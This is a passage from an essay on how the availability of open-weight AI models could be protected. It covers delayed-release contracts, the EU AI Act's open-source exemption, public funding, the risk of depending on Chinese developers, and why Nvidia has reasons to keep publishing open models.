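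This threat is weaker against the owner of a model, because volunteers rarely have the compute to build a successor and would also need to know how the owner trained the original. Publishing the training data and code makes it easier for others to continue the work, which is one practical reason to care about the Open Source Initiative's strict definition.

A company could also sign a contract to publish each model's weights a fixed time after launch, say nine months, unless an independent body found that this would be too dangerous. An unconditional promise would be more credible, but it would take away the freedom to stop being open, which Bostrom wanted developers to have in the final stage. Meta's independent directors will approve its criteria for safe releases, but that arrangement doesn't oblige Meta to publish a model that meets them.

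The European Union's AI Act already gives companies a small reward for openness by sparing open-source models some of the documentation it requires for others. Constantin observes, however, that this exemption excludes frontier models, because it does not cover models that pose what the Act calls systemic risk. The European Commission's guidelines also exclude licences that require a separate agreement for some commercial uses, which seems to rule out Muse Spark Open's. The exemption therefore favours real open-source licences for less capable models and does not encourage companies to open their strongest ones. This may be deliberate, given the risks of releasing such models.

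Public money can create developers that have no product to protect. A government can make publication a condition of a grant, and it can fund public institutions such as the Swiss consortium that released its weights, data and code. In August 2025 the US National Science Foundation and Nvidia together promised the Allen Institute for AI $152 million over five years for fully open models. That is only slightly more than MiniMax, one of the smaller Chinese developers, spent on research computing in a single year. Public projects on this scale can keep useful open models available, but they are unlikely to keep up with the most advanced models. Governments also change their minds, so public funding is reliable only while the grant lasts.

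Most of the protection at present comes from the number of companies that publish. If five developers each had an even chance of closing their models next year, and decided independently, the chance that all five would close would be about 3 per cent. But the strongest companies that publish are all under one government, China's. If there were a 10 per cent chance that Beijing would ban the export of advanced weights, the chance of losing all the Chinese developers at once would be at least 10 per cent, however many there were and however sincere their intentions.

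Developers elsewhere therefore add more security than their rankings suggest. Lambert estimates that until October 2026, more than 20 Chinese open models were better than the best Western one. Muse Spark Open and Beam, the first model from the American company Reflection, have narrowed that gap, and he has heard rumours of more American releases.

Nvidia may be the most dependable of the Western publishers of open models, even though Riley shows its Nemotron 3 Ultra far behind Muse Spark Open on a test of office work. Nvidia sells chips to almost everyone who trains or runs a model. Each open model creates more customers for those chips, while a world with only two or three AI companies would leave Nvidia with a few very powerful buyers. Its complementary asset, chips, is tied much more closely to open models than Meta's advertising is, and closing its models would make commercial sense only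 if Nvidia changed its whole business.
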